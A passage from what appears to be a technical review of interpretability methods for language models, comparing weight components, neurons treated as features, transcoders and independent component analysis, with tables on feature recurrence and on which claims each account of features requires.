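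Weight components are no easier to name. To measure how coherent a component's examples are, Bushnaq and colleagues asked a judge which of five texts did not activate it. When they ignored components with an importance below 0.1, the scores were close to those of ordinary transcoders. Some components have a clear description, such as one that activates on the word "it". Two others tend to activate just after the first token of a text, but their automatic labels don't mention this. In attention layers, a component's effect also depends on the other components it interacts with.

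The biggest doubt is whether the components are as faithful to the model as the method intends. The output's divergence from the original model was 0.83 after the researchers searched for harmful combinations for 20 steps, and 25.3 after 160 steps. They argue that complete robustness might not be desirable, and note that one would first have to accept that a real network has such mechanisms. The method has been demonstrated only on a small model, so it is not yet clear whether a large one would have a similarly stable list of components.

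### Neurons again

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed too polysemantic to study one by one. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question whether SAEs were necessary. They treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units and keep only the strongest activations on each token.

They then compared these units with the features of 13 public transcoders. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same directions as those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features make up 6 to 37 percent of the dictionary but 58 to 83 percent of feature activations.

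Neuron features are also more stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that had a close match in the other run.

| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

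Only about 22,000 features in the million-feature dictionary recur, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting each sign separately. The engineers who designed the model chose the number of neurons, even though the similar counts make the recurring features look like a definite list. More than half of the recurring features are not neuron features, so neurons do not fully explain why features recur.

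Features that don't match a neuron may partly reflect their random starting weights. In one TopK transcoder, the median cosine similarity between these features' final and starting encoder directions was 0.48, while features that matched a neuron kept almost none of their starting direction. In a transcoder with learned thresholds, however, most features still in use had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

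With a small trained correction, the strongest neurons reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore seems to matter little for the model's behaviour.

The main objection to treating neurons as features is still polysemanticity. Judges could distinguish neurons about as easily as transcoder features when they saw the strongest examples, but did worse with neurons when the examples came from the whole activation range. *NeuronScope* (2026) tries to address this by sorting a neuron's activations into groups and describing each group separately, so one neuron can have several descriptions. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites Cammarata's more optimistic proposal that many apparently unrelated meanings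 come from a neuron generalising across related patterns.

Some concepts have no dedicated neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. For 75.6 percent of the 1,500 phrases, the phrase appeared in the best transcoder feature's strongest example, but it almost never appeared in the best neuron's. In another case, Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons when translating the Russian word for "red", while the transcoder had features specifically for red, each mixing two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

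A neuron may also have a real role that is hard to put into words. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe 28 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses for addition, which respond to numbers in repeating patterns with different periods. When they removed the contributions of the matching transcoder features, accuracy fell from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. A formula would describe such a neuron better than a phrase, and the neuron would make most sense alongside the others, like a digit in a binary counter.

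### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older statistical method that looks for directions along which the data's values are as far as possible from a normal distribution. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, adapted it to language models. They scale every activation vector to the same length, centre the vectors, and transform them so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. They then rotate the axes to find the least normal directions.

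Searching for directions with heavy-tailed distributions could find meaningful ones, because such directions are more likely to isolate one rare property. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and it is 0 for a normal distribution. A property that is fully present on 1 percent of tokens and absent from the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95. A direction that mixes 100 independent properties of this kind equally has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.95, because sums of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution.

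Liu and Han had experts label 150 randomly chosen components from three models. They found a usable label for 142 and were highly confident in 127. A second expert tested those 127 with matched sentences and rejected none, although six were only partly supported. For instance, the component labelled "after" scored −22.4 on "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", but only −1.0 when "when" replaced "after". (The sign is part of the label, since the two ends of one component can have different meanings.)

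These labeling results are impressive, but the experts did not label SAE features in the same way, so we can't conclude that ICA components are easier to name. Part of the success may also come from ICA's search for components whose values are far from normally distributed. Liu and Han found that the least normal components tend to depend on less context, and a pattern in one or two words is easier to describe than one that depends on a whole paragraph.

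ICA can find at most as many components as the activation vector has dimensions, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the model has many more features than that, and ICA must leave out or combine most of them. Liu and Han present ICA as a complement to SAEs that needs little compute. The *ICA Lens* website reports that some components have a close SAE counterpart but many do not, so the two methods do not produce the same list.

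In November 2026, Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced a release with 8.6 million neurons from nine models, 1.3 million community explanations and the ICA components. A neuron, an SAE feature and an independent component can now all have a short description on the same site, which makes them easier to compare. The claim that each is a real unit needs different evidence.

### Which claims each account needs

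The accounts depend on the three claims to different degrees.

| Account | Directions | A definite list | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs find real units imperfectly | Needed | Needed | Needed only to make the units readable |
| A resolution for each task | Needed for SAEs to work well | Not needed | Needed at the chosen resolution |
| Tools for finding hypotheses | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for enough features to be worth testing |
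| Multi-dimensional features | Needed only as parts of a larger unit | Needed for the larger units, but not for points on them | Not needed |
| Weight components | Needed for what each component reads and writes | Needed | Not needed |
| Neurons | Supplied by the weights | Supplied by the architecture | Not needed |
| Independent components | Needed | Needed only up to the number of dimensions | Not needed |

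The same result can therefore be evidence against one account but not another. If retraining an SAE produces different features, that is a problem for anyone who thinks SAEs recover a definite list, but not for someone who uses SAEs to suggest hypotheses about headlines. A feature that no one can describe is useless for suggesting hypotheses, but it could still be a real unit of the model.

Some of these accounts may describe the same thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked in Gemma 3 4B for features that track position within a line, and seven of the eight clearest each closely followed the response of a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues had described similar features in Claude as points along a curve. A set of neurons could trace out such a curve, and a sparse dictionary could then copy those neurons as separate features. We could decide whether the neuron or the curve is the unit only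 if we knew whether later layers respond to each neuron separately or only to the position on the curve that the neurons jointly represent.
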